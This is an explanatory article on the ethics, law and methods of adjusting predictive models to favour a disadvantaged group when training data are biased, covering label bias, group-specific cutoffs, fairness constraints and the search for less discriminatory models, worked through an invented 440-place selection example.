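# Favouring a Disadvantaged Group to Offset Biased Data: The Ethics and Law of Compensatory Adjustment in Algorithmic Decisions

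## What does it mean to offset biased data in a decision rule?

Compensatory adjustment is a deliberate change to a predictive model, or to the cutoff for its scores, that raises a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision in order to offset bias in the data. The issue arises wherever organisations use predictions to decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place, extra medical care or release before trial. The models learn from records of past cases, which come from societies where some groups had worse schools, worse medical care or more police attention than others. A model that predicts well from such records tends to carry these differences into its predictions.

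The debate is older than machine learning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that psychometricians, who design and check tests, have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s. If race or sex is hidden from a model, other information usually gives it away. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) mentions street address, which often reveals race, and time spent in a job, which is correlated with sex because some women leave work to care for family. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) reports a consensus that blinding a model does not stop it from having discriminatory effects. Anyone who wants to reduce those effects therefore has to consider the protected attribute (race, sex or another characteristic whose use in decisions the law restricts) at some stage. The legal scholar Anupam Chander called this "algorithmic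 affirmative action", after the American name for measures that favour members of a disadvantaged group. The European name is positive action.

### Scores, cutoffs and base rates

To build a model, developers collect past cases and label each one a success or a failure, which is called the recorded outcome. A bank might label borrowers by whether they missed more than a certain number of payments. Software looks for patterns that connect the outcome to everything else on file, and uses them to calculate a score that estimates how likely a new applicant is to succeed. The organisation sets a cutoff, the lowest score that earns a favourable decision. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome.

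Someone has to decide what counts as success. Bent imagines a city that wants to predict who will make a good fire captain. The city could label its past captains by the fire chief's ratings, their crews' performance or emergency response times. Each choice would give a different set of "good" captains, and so a different model.

In an invented example, an organisation has 440 places and 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, the disadvantaged group. A model gives each applicant a high, middle or low score.

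| Score | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Share who succeed, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 40 | 75% |
| Middle | 200 | 60 | 60% |
| Low | 200 | 100 | 30% |
| All | 800 | 200 | |

Group A has 300 + 120 + 60 = 480 expected successes, a recorded base rate of 60%. Group B has 30 + 36 + 30 = 96, or 48%. Gaps of this size are common. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tabulate the datasets that fairness researchers use most. In the data for COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, 61% of white and 48% of Black defendants have no recorded reoffence. In a German credit dataset, 73% of people over 25 are labelled good credit risks, against 58% of younger people.

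In the invented case, a given score predicts the same success rate in both groups, which is three in four for high scorers. The whole gap arises because half of A's applicants score high and only a fifth of B's do. With real scores, people with the same score can have different outcomes depending on their group. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million Americans. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of white individuals fell delinquent in the next four years. A lender who uses that score already overestimates how often Black borrowers will avoid delinquency, whereas the organisation in the invented case has scores that are equally accurate for both groups.

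### Where the gap comes from

The twelve-point gap may be a real difference caused by past injustice, it may come from errors in the records, or it may arise because the people in the data are a poor sample of the people the model will score. A remedy that suits one of these causes can be useless against another.

Real differences between groups are the hardest to think about, because the data record them accurately. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish the potential people have at birth from the abilities they have when they are assessed. Two people may be born with the same talent for selling. If one goes to a better school and has better-connected parents, that person may really be the better salesperson by the time both apply for a sales job. Hertweck et al. call this "life's bias" and leave open how much of it is unjust, though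 they say it plainly is when wrongful stereotypes produce it.

In credit data, for example, Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73% of Black and 36% of white Americans had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report. Differences in income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35% of such gaps, and childhood explains more. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimated that where people grow up accounts for at least half of the gap between hometowns. Their evidence that the same holds for the gap between races is only suggestive. They raise the possibility that old shocks still matter, such as the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served people freed from slavery. If that is right, the overdue debts are real, but injustice contributed to them.

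Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcome that is worse for one group than for another. Ceccon and colleagues measure it as the share of the disadvantaged group's true successes that the records show as failures. Group B's 96 recorded successes could also arise if 120 of its members had succeeded, the same 60% as in group A, and the records had missed one in five. Mitchell and colleagues give an example from lending. Immigrant communities have often borrowed and repaid informally, so bank records understate how reliably their members repay. A similar problem occurs in criminal justice, where developers usually measure crime by arrests, and police arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct.

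When labels are wrong, standard accuracy figures can mislead. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) observes that a prediction that differs from a faulty label may be correct, although it is counted as a mistake. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a simplified setting where the label error depends only on group membership. It shows that the bias a model inherits depends on how far the records favour one group on average and how well an applicant's file reveals their group. Deleting the protected attribute does little partly because the rest of the file can still reveal it.

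Unrepresentative samples are the most familiar cause. Amazon trained an experimental hiring tool on ten years of job applications, most of them from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". A less visible version, which Mitchell and colleagues call selective labels, affects nearly every lender. A bank can observe repayment only among the people it lent to, so its data contain no outcomes for anyone it turned down.

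Sampling bias gets the most attention, perhaps too much. Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data of seven standard datasets in controlled ways. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group, up to all of them, and in others they changed that group's successes to failures. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the field had assumed, and false labels did more, especially when other features revealed group membership. The experiment treats the original labels as true, which is a large assumption for arrest records.

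The causes of bias are hard to tell apart, and researchers disagree about them in the best-known dataset, COMPAS. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the racial gap in that data as social bias, arguing that the arrest data resemble the population, so better sampling would not remove the gap. It attributes about 79% of the bias in the output to the data and 21% to the model itself. Ceccon and colleagues cite police targeting of poorer neighbourhoods as a textbook case of label bias, which would mean that bad measurement causes at least part of the gap. Both accounts may be partly right. Recorded outcomes alone cannot separate social bias from label bias, because a group that fails more often and a group whose successes go unrecorded look identical in the data. Separating them takes outside evidence, such as a second measure of the outcome that does not depend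 on the process suspected of bias.

### Measuring, repairing and favouring

People use "debiasing" for three activities that differ a great deal in what they do to applicants.

Measuring a disparity means collecting data on group membership and comparing results. An organisation that learns it would accept 50% of group A's applicants and 20% of group B's has not yet favoured either group. Kim notes that collecting demographic information is so common that it rarely attracts comment, let alone a lawsuit. The measurement can still mislead if the labels used to judge performance are wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this on software that outlines objects in images. As the researchers corrupted more of the labels for one group in a set of face photographs, the performance gap measured against those labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true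 gap, measured against clean labels, grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect" and warns that closing the apparent gap could widen the real one.

Repairing data means correcting the data a model learns from. Kim's main example is an employer whose supervisors consistently rated Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues. The employer drops the ratings and retrains the model. White candidates may do worse as a result, but in Kim's view they had no claim to the advantage that the false ratings gave them. Other repairs include gathering more data on an under-represented group and choosing a better outcome to predict. The standard example of choosing a better outcome is a health-care model that used medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less at the same level of illness, so the model understated their need. Predicting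 chronic illness instead substantially reduced the disparity. After such repairs, everyone is still scored in the same way and held to the same cutoff.

Favouring a group in the decision means that membership itself improves a person's chance of a favourable outcome. The simplest method is a group-specific threshold, a different cutoff score for each group. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, illustrate it with two loan cutoffs and argue that the result is functionally the same as affirmative action if the credit score is relabelled as an admissions score. Kim lists two similar methods: taking the same top percentage from each group, and transforming one group's scores until the selection rates match.

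Kim objects that scholars such as Bent and Ho and Xiang treat nearly any attention to race as a preference that needs special justification. The objection is fair up to a point, since an employer who throws out dishonest ratings is doing something different from one who lowers a cutoff. But the line between repair and preference is less sharp than Kim's clearest examples suggest. A developer could keep reweighting the training data until group B received exactly 44% of what it applied for, and call the result repair. A better guide is whether the developer is trying to make the records accurate or to reach a chosen distribution of places. If group B's lower scores are accurate, the records need no repair, and only a change in the decision, or in the schools and neighbourhoods behind the scores, will alter who gets in.

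American law distinguishes two ways a decision rule can discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer may show that workers need to reach the shelves, and the applicants may answer that providing step stools is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026) now reads disparate impact as covering only practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination, though existing case law still governs employers,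 as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* explains.

These terms reflect two views of what discrimination law is for. Under anti-classification, the law forbids sorting people by protected attributes, whatever the aim. Under anti-subordination, the law exists to end the lower standing of disadvantaged groups. *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* (Driver, 2024) traces the modern form of anti-subordination to a 1976 article by the law professor Owen Fiss. Segregated schools are wrong under both views, but the views differ on affirmative action, which anti-classification rules out and most defenders of anti-subordination accept. Driver adds that some opponents of affirmative action also appeal to anti-subordination, arguing that preferences mark their beneficiaries as inferior.

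### Three ways to fill 440 places

Suppose the organisation selects its 440 high scorers, 400 from A and 40 from B. At a 75% success rate, it can expect 330 of them to succeed. On the recorded figures, no other selection of 440 people would be expected to do better, because nobody left out has more than a 60% chance of success. But B's selection rate is 20%, two-fifths of A's 50%, and US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of disparate impact.

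Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would in fact succeed, each group be selected at the same rate. Taking only high scorers reaches 300 of the 480 such people in A (62.5%) and 30 of the 96 in B (31.25%). To close the gap, the organisation can give places to some number *x* of B's middle scorers and refuse the same number of A's high scorers. The two rates are equal when

(300 − 0.75*x*) / 480 = (30 + 0.6*x*) / 96,

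which gives *x* = 40. The organisation then takes 360 people from A and 80 from B. It reaches 270 of 480 in one group and 54 of 96 in the other, 56.25% in both, and expects 324 successes.

Demographic parity requires selecting the same share of each group, whatever its base rate. With 440 places for 1,000 applicants, the rate is 44%, which means 352 people from A and 88 from B. The expected successes are 264 from A, 30 from B's high scorers and 28.8 from the 48 middle scorers selected from B, or 322.8 in all.

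| Rule | Taken from A | Taken from B | Share of A and B taken | Share taken of those who would succeed, A and B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 400 | 40 | 50% and 20% | 62.5% and 31.25% | 330 |
| Equal opportunity | 360 | 80 | 45% and 40% | 56.25% and 56.25% | 324 |
| Demographic parity | 352 | 88 | 44% and 44% | 55% and 61.25% | 322.8 |

The two adjusted rules give similar results in this case, but demographic parity takes eight more people from B, so a person who would succeed has a better chance of a place in B than in A. When base rates differ and the score is imperfect, the organisation has to choose which kind of equality it wants.

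The loss in performance is small. Each exchange replaces a 75% chance of success with a 60% chance, which lowers expected successes by 0.15. Forty exchanges therefore lose 6 expected successes and forty-eight lose 7.2, about 2% of the original 330 in either case. These figures assume the recorded outcomes are accurate. If the records undercount B's successes, the adjusted rules may lose less than this or even produce more successes than the original rule.

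The loss to individuals is less evenly spread. A displaced applicant is someone selected under the unadjusted rule and refused under the adjusted one. Equal opportunity displaces 40 applicants and demographic parity 48, all high scorers from A. The model cannot rank A's high scorers against each other, so suppose the organisation draws lots. Each of the 400 then has a 10% risk of refusal under equal opportunity and a 12% risk under demographic parity. Of the 40 applicants displaced under equal opportunity, 30 would have succeeded, while 24 of the 40 who replace them will. The definition of a displaced applicant leaves out A's 200 middle scorers, who get no places under any of the three rules. A middle scorer from B has the same 60% chance of success, but has a two-in-three chance of a place under equal opportunity and a four-in-five chance under demographic parity.

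What the organisation owes the 40 or 48 displaced applicants from A depends partly on whether the records are accurate. If they are, these applicants lose places they were more likely to use well than the applicants who replace them, to make up for an injustice that most of them did nothing to cause. If the records are wrong, some of the displaced applicants may have been ahead in the queue only because of the error.

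## How can a model be made to favour a group, and must it know who belongs to it?

An organisation that wants group B to get more places can change the training data, the training process, or the finished model's decisions. Every method requires someone to know who belongs to the group, but not always when the model scores a new applicant. The timing matters because much of the technical work assumes that the law bars a model from taking race or sex as an input but allows developers to use them in building it.

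### Changing the training data

Around 2010 the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed the two standard ways of altering training data. One of them, relabelling, changes some recorded outcomes. In the invented example, the recorded base rate across both groups is 57.6%. To bring each group to about that level, a developer turns 19 of B's recorded failures into successes and 19 of A's successes into failures. A preliminary model ranks everyone, and the developer flips the highest-ranked failures in B and the lowest-ranked successes in A, because those cases are closest to the borderline. The developer then trains the final model on the altered records.

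If the records missed one in five of B's successes, or 24 people, then relabelling 19 of B's failures as successes is close to the right number. But the procedure uses no evidence about any single record, so it may relabel the wrong people. Missing successes in B also wouldn't justify relabelling 19 of A's successes as failures.

Reweighting keeps the outcomes as they are but changes how much each case counts. A case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome that would be expected if success were unrelated to group, divided by the actual number. At the overall success rate, B would have 115.2 successes, but it has 96, so each counts as 1.2 cases. The same calculation gives weights of 0.82 for B's failures, 0.96 for A's successes and 1.06 for A's failures.

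Reweighting doesn't guarantee that anyone new gets a place. Suppose the organisation retrains on the reweighted cases and gives the model only each applicant's score band (high, middle or low), not their group. The estimated success rate of high scorers moves from 75% to 74%, middle scorers stay at 60%, and low scorers go from 30% to 31%. The order is the same, so the same 440 people get in. Reweighting can move places to group B only if it changes how the model ranks applicants, which requires giving the model other information that differs between the groups, such as neighbourhood.

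### Changing the training

Ordinary training searches for the model settings that make the average prediction error as small as possible. A fairness constraint limits the search to settings under which the groups' selection rates are close:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ loss(prediction*ᵢ*, outcome*ᵢ*), subject to |*q*_A − *q*_B| ≤ *ε*

Here *n* is the number of training cases, *q*_A and *q*_B are the shares of each group that the model would select, and *ε* is the largest gap the developer will accept. With *ε* = 0 this is demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the developer calculates *q*_A and *q*_B only among people whose recorded outcome is a success. A penalty does a similar job by putting a price on the gap:

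minimise (1/*n*) Σ loss(prediction*ᵢ*, outcome*ᵢ*) + *λ*|*q*_A − *q*_B|

Raising *λ* buys a smaller gap at the cost of more prediction error.

Training a model to equalise selection rates directly is difficult because the rates change only when somebody crosses the cutoff, and most of the small adjustments made in training move nobody across. Developers therefore replace the gap between the groups' rates with a smoother measure, usually the correlation between group membership and the score. This measure only approximates the gap, so constrained training often stops well short of parity.

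### Changing the decisions

Developers can also leave the model alone and adjust its output. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equal opportunity and a way to achieve it. Their method sets a separate cutoff for each group on the existing score, choosing the cutoffs that meet the requirement with the smallest expected loss. Each group has a cutoff that accepts any given share of its future successes, so the problem is to find the best share to use for all groups. The method uses only each applicant's score and group, but it requires the group of every applicant at the time of decision.

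A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires that people who would fail be selected at the same rate in each group. One fixed cutoff per group usually can't meet both conditions. Hardt and colleagues solve this by allowing a group to have a lower and an upper cutoff, with applicants who score between them selected by lottery.

Re-ranking applies the same idea where the output is an ordered list, such as search results for a recruiter. The software sorts each group by score and merges the lists so that, say, two of every ten names come from group B. A similar method converts scores into percentiles within each group, so that a Black defendant rated riskier than 90% of Black defendants gets the same new score as a white defendant rated riskier than 90% of white defendants. Applying one cutoff to the new scores is equivalent to applying a separate cutoff to each group's old scores.

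### Why the most accurate rule has two cutoffs

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that, under several common fairness requirements, the best rule gives each group its own cutoff. They studied detention before trial, but the argument is easier to follow with an example about filling places.

Let *p* be the probability that a person succeeds, given everything on file, and let *c* be the cost of a place, measured in successes. Selecting that person is worth *p* − *c* on average. With no fairness requirement, the best rule uses the same cutoff for every group and selects everyone for whom *p* is at least *c*.

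If the organisation must select the same share of each group, fixing that share also fixes the number of places each group gets, and the only remaining choice is who gets them. The best rule gives them to the top scorers in each group. If a rule instead accepted a member of B with a 50% chance of success and rejected one with a 60% chance, swapping the two would add 0.1 expected successes without changing B's selection rate. Each group's cutoff is therefore whatever score fills its quota, and the two cutoffs will be equal only by coincidence. In the invented example, demographic parity puts A's cutoff among its high scorers and B's among its middle scorers.

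The proof is harder when the requirement concerns mistakes, for example that the court detain the same share of harmless defendants in each group. Suppose a court detains some low-risk members of a group and releases some high-risk ones. Low-risk detainees are more likely to be harmless, so the court can release a few of them and detain a larger number of high-risk defendants without detaining more harmless people overall. The new rule prevents more crime at the same error rate. The court can keep improving the rule this way until it detains everyone above some level of risk in that group and nobody below it.

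The theorem assumes that *p* is the true probability, that scores vary smoothly, and that only immediate costs and benefits matter. Biased records can make the wrong cutoffs look the most accurate.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the trade-off using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model without race to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and found that adding race did not improve it. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Detention is the unfavourable decision, so a higher cutoff favours a group. For instance, a court might detain white defendants at a 10% risk and Black defendants only at 20%.

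| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cutoff would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Same detention rate for each race | 17% | 9% |
| Same detention rate among people who would commit no violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Same detention rate among people with a similar number of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cutoff also had drawbacks. It detained 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among people who went on to commit no violent crime, it detained 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. The estimated rise in crime is based on arrests in one county, so any label bias in those arrests also affects the estimate.

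A single cutoff doesn't prove that no group was favoured. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is 30% or more. In both groups, 20% of people reoffend. The official uses past arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and detains those at 40%. For white defendants, the official ignores past arrests and gives everyone a score of 20%. All the scores are correct on average and everyone faces the same cutoff, but no white defendant is detained.

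Hardt and colleagues found a similar limit on what statistics can reveal by constructing two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, or something like the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only income, which actually determines repayment and differs between the groups. Adjusting the score removes profiling in the first world and introduces a preference in the second. Yet the scores, outcomes and group memberships have exactly the same statistical pattern in both, so no test that uses only those three things can distinguish the two worlds.

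### Training with the attribute and deciding without it

Race-aware training with race-blind use is meant to avoid openly setting different cutoffs for different groups. The developer uses the protected attribute to relabel data or calculate a fairness penalty, but leaves it out of the finished model's inputs. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined how such models raise a group's selection rate without data on who belongs to it.

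A model that isn't given group membership can still favour a group by using other information correlated with membership. If that information completely reveals the group, a flexible enough model can work out each person's group and apply a different cutoff to each group. Lipton and colleagues see no reason why that model should be less legally suspect than one with two explicit cutoffs.

More often, a person's file only partly reveals which group they belong to. To show what happens then, the researchers simulated 2,000 job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of it against 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained to equalise hiring rates without using sex as an input nearly did so by giving credit for long hair. Several women with 12 or more years of experience lost jobs they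 would have got under the old rule because their hair was short, while some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

Hair length is an unrealistic input for a hiring model, so the researchers repeated the test on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. They then trained an ordinary model and one with a fairness constraint, neither of which used sex as an input. The other details in the applications, including country and field of interest, predicted sex only slightly better than chance. In the test data, the constrained model rejected 43 students whom the ordinary model admitted. Five of them were women whose other details made them look male, so a constraint meant to offset bias against women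 led to their rejection.

The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, the most it could achieve. Separate cutoffs for men and women reached a slightly higher 78.3% with the same accuracy, and could make the rates roughly equal while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. The researchers also compared the methods on five public datasets. The percentages below give one group's selection rate as a share of the other's, so 100% is parity.

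| Dataset | No adjustment | Blind model with constraint | Separate cutoffs, same accuracy as blind model | Accuracy before and after constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 52.9% | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 102% | 100.3% | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100.0% | 0.82, 0.74 |
| Staff leaving | 65% | 69% | 100.4% | 0.87, 0.86 |
| Customers leaving | 49% | 84% | 100.2% | 0.80, 0.79 |

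The blind model did about as well on the marketing data and much worse on most of the other datasets. Some of the gap is due to the particular method, which relies on the rough stand-in for the selection gap. On the credit data, the blind model lost both accuracy and parity, which a better method might avoid.

The general disadvantage would remain, by the swap argument above. When each group's share of places is fixed, separate cutoffs fill those places with the group's most promising members. A blind rule that selects anyone else must take people with a lower chance of success, so it can at best match the cutoffs. The proof covers requirements on selection rates and does not directly apply to equal opportunity. It also assumes good estimates of each person's chances, which are hard to get for a small group.

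Blind use can also give people bad incentives. Developers can improve a blind model's parity by adding information that predicts group membership but is irrelevant to the job. Applicants may change their behaviour too. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers a graduate programme in computer science whose blind model favours applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marks down those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who wants to work in machine learning does worse under that model, which reinforces the pattern that put few women there.

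Blind use gives two applicants with identical files the same decision, whereas separate cutoffs can give them different ones if one is in A and the other in B. Someone who thinks this kind of equality is what matters may accept the loss of accuracy and the odd results for short-haired women. But the blind model still adjusts for group membership by guessing who belongs to which group.

### Searching among equally accurate models

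The remaining method is to train many models for the same task and, among those that are equally accurate, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups, without changing the data or the cutoffs. Models with the same overall accuracy often disagree about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) illustrates this with two models that are both right for 80% of people but make different mistakes, and so produce different gaps between groups. American law sometimes gives firms a reason to look for such a model.

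This is compatible with the finding that parity reduces accuracy, because the threshold theorem starts from the best predictions that the available information allows. From there, any reduction in the gap lowers accuracy. In the invented example, the three score bands are all the information there is, so no search would find a model that narrows the gap without losing accuracy. Real models learn from limited samples and fall short of the best predictions, so a different model may be as accurate and less unequal.

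*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives a formula for how accurate a model must be before equalising selection rates has to reduce its value. In the invented example, without the limit on places, a perfect rule would select all 480 people in A and all 96 in B who will succeed. It could then equalise the two rates at 60% by also selecting 24 people from B who will fail. If a rule's value is the share of successes it selects minus the share of failures, the perfect rule has a value of 1, the equalised rule 0.94, and selecting the 440 high scorers only 0.31. Any rule with a value below 0.94 has an alternative that is at least as good and selects both groups at the same rate.

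The less discriminatory alternative exists in theory, but only someone who already knew every outcome could specify it. Laufer and colleagues warn against assuming that such models are available or easy to find. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, although getting close to it need not.

They retrained models on reshuffled samples or with new random settings. From up to 100 candidates at a time, they picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data, then measured its gap on another. On census records used to predict high incomes, the chosen model's gap was smaller than the average candidate's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also performed slightly better at the task, while logistic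 regression performed worse. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no reliable improvement.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on income, employment and mortgage data. The highest and lowest disparities among the models often differed by about 20%, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%. Those are the extremes among thousands of models, so a firm should expect a smaller reduction in disparity. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The paper offers a stopping rule that uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on the likely gain from training one more, so that a firm can show a court it had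 reason to stop. The experiments used samples of 3,000 records, but lenders often have hundreds of thousands or more. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on that much data to differ less, which would leave less to gain from searching.

Retraining the same kind of model is the narrowest way to search for a less discriminatory one. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, instead use exact optimisation to check whether such a model exists, given limits on how many good borrowers it may refuse and how many bad ones it may accept. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that a random forest and a linear model can be equally accurate for quite different reasons, which suggests comparing types of model too.

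Most lenders do something simpler. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American lending. Most of those who described a search said they removed one input at a time and retrained. A few built thousands of models and took the fairest within 1 to 2% of the best performance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports similar tolerances, along with a looser one that accepts any model better than the lender's previous version. So an "equally accurate" model is often slightly less accurate, in exchange for more equality. Some modellers refuse even a small loss of accuracy. One vendor said they treat a change in the sixth decimal place of an accuracy measure as meaningful, and another asked why lenders let a model decay by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it but won't accept such a loss to reduce a disparity.

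The search needs group data only to measure each candidate model's gap. Lenders often lack even that data, so they estimate race from surnames and addresses. Many also keep the data from the people who build the models. One engineer said that a modeller may be told a model failed the test but not be allowed to see why. A lawyer at another lender said that modellers there could run an automatic bias check during development, but only a limited number of times, because with 150 runs the tool would become "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information". The worry is reasonable, since a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the gap closes is doing by hand what a fairness penalty does automatically, and can end up with the same proxies.

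Some applicants lose out under this method too. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that the decision about a person changes from one equally good model to another. An applicant can therefore miss a place because the firm chose one model over an equally good one, though without the search a random setting might have determined that choice.

In the table, two people have "identical files" if they match on everything the organisation knows except the protected attribute. The answers for the first two methods assume that the developer leaves that attribute out of the model's inputs.

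| Method | When the attribute is used | Can people with identical files get different decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling or reweighting | Before training | No |
| Fairness constraint or penalty | During training | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | When deciding each case | Yes, if they belong to different groups; under equalized odds, sometimes within one group, by lottery |
| Re-ranking or within-group percentiles | When ordering or scoring each list | Yes, if they belong to different groups |
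| Search among equally accurate models | When comparing finished models | No, though a different choice of model could change the decision for both |

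## When does the adjustment make decisions more accurate, and when less?

Based on the recorded figures in the invented example, equal opportunity reduced the organisation's 330 expected successes by 6, and demographic parity reduced them by 7.2. Both losses disappear if the records missed one in five of group B's successes. The files and scores would stay the same, but B would have 120 real successes rather than the recorded 96. Its high scorers would succeed 93.75% of the time, its middle scorers 75% and its low scorers 37.5%, and its true base rate would be 60%, the same as A's.

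A middle scorer from B is then as likely to succeed as a high scorer from A, so exchanging one for the other does not change the expected number of successes. Selecting only high scorers yields 300 successes from A and 37.5 from B, equal opportunity yields 270 and 67.5, and demographic parity yields 264 and 73.5. The total is 337.5 under each rule, and no other selection of 440 people would do better. Of the 40 people whom equal opportunity displaces, 30 would have succeeded, and 30 of the 40 who replace them will succeed.

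The result depends on how many successes the records missed and whose they were.

| Successes in B that the records missed | B's true base rate | High scorers only | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 330 | 324 | 322.8 |
| One in ten, evenly across scores | 53.3% | 333.3 | 330 | 329.3 |
| One in five, evenly | 60% | 337.5 | 337.5 | 337.5 |
| One in four, evenly | 64% | 340 | 342 | 342.4 |
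| One in five overall, all of them middle scorers | 60% | 330 | 340 | 342 |
| One in five overall, all of them low scorers | 60% | 330 | 324 | 322.8 |

If the misses are spread evenly, the adjustment breaks even when their share, *ν*, is 20%, because B's middle scorers then succeed as often as A's high scorers: 0.6 / (1 − *ν*) = 0.75. The adjustment leads to fewer successes if the share is lower and more if it is higher.

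This is consistent with the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that a single cutoff is the most accurate rule, because they assume that the scores are true probabilities. If the records understate B's chances by a fifth, a cutoff of 60% on B's recorded chances is a cutoff of 75% on its real ones. Using a lower cutoff for B's recorded chances can therefore apply the same real cutoff to both groups.

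### Why equal opportunity can survive faulty records

An organisation can calculate equal opportunity only from recorded successes, but this does no harm when misses are even. The equal opportunity rule selects 54 of B's 96 recorded successes and 67.5 of its 120 real ones. Both shares are 56.25%, the same as in A. They match because the recorded successes are a random sample of the real ones, and a rule that uses only people's files will select the same share of a random sample as of the whole group. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove this for any decision rule and any population, without assuming that the two groups are alike.

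The result no longer holds if the data misses successes more often at some scores than at others. If all 24 missing successes belong to low scorers, the same rule still selects 54 of B's recorded successes, but these are only 45% of its 120 real ones. The rule appears equal in the recorded data but still favours A. Lending could produce this pattern, since people who borrow and repay informally have thin credit files and therefore low scores.

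The adjustment also does not work properly when failures are recorded as successes. The share of recorded successes that a rule selects is then a weighted average of the shares it selects of real successes and real failures. A group with many false successes in its records can appear to be treated worse than it is, because a good rule turns down people whose failures were recorded as successes.

### Recovering the best rule from biased data

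Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain assumptions, training on biased records with an equal opportunity constraint produces the rule that is most accurate on the true outcomes.

Blum and Stangl assume that data are unlimited and that the best possible rule accepts the same share of each group. Everyone the rule accepts succeeds with probability 1 − *η*, and everyone it rejects succeeds with probability *η*, which is below one half and the same for both groups. The groups therefore have equal base rates. The rule may use group membership, because different details may signal success in A and in B. The records for A are correct. In B, some people are missing from the data, and a share *ν* of the remaining successes are recorded as failures. Successes go missing or are mislabelled at random.

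If wrong labels are the only problem, their condition for success simplifies to

1 − 2*η* > 2*rν*(1 − *η*),

where *r* is B's share of the population. Take *r* = 20% and *η* = 25%. Ordinary training goes badly wrong once the records miss more than a third of B's successes. Fewer than half of the people in B whom the best rule would accept then have a recorded success, so the rule that fits the records best rejects everyone in B. With the constraint, training finds the right rule however many successes the records miss, short of all of them.

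The proof has four steps.

1. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records, by the random-sample argument.
2. Any rival rule differs from the best one by rejecting people it should accept, accepting people it should reject, or both. If it does both within a group, the developer can shrink both kinds of mistake together while holding the share of accepted successes fixed, and the error on the records falls. The strongest rivals therefore make one kind of mistake, and equal opportunity forces them to make it to the same extent in both groups.
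3. The error on the records changes in a straight line as that extent grows, so the lowest error lies at one end of the line. Only three candidates remain: the best rule, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone.
4. The condition ensures that the best rule beats the other two.

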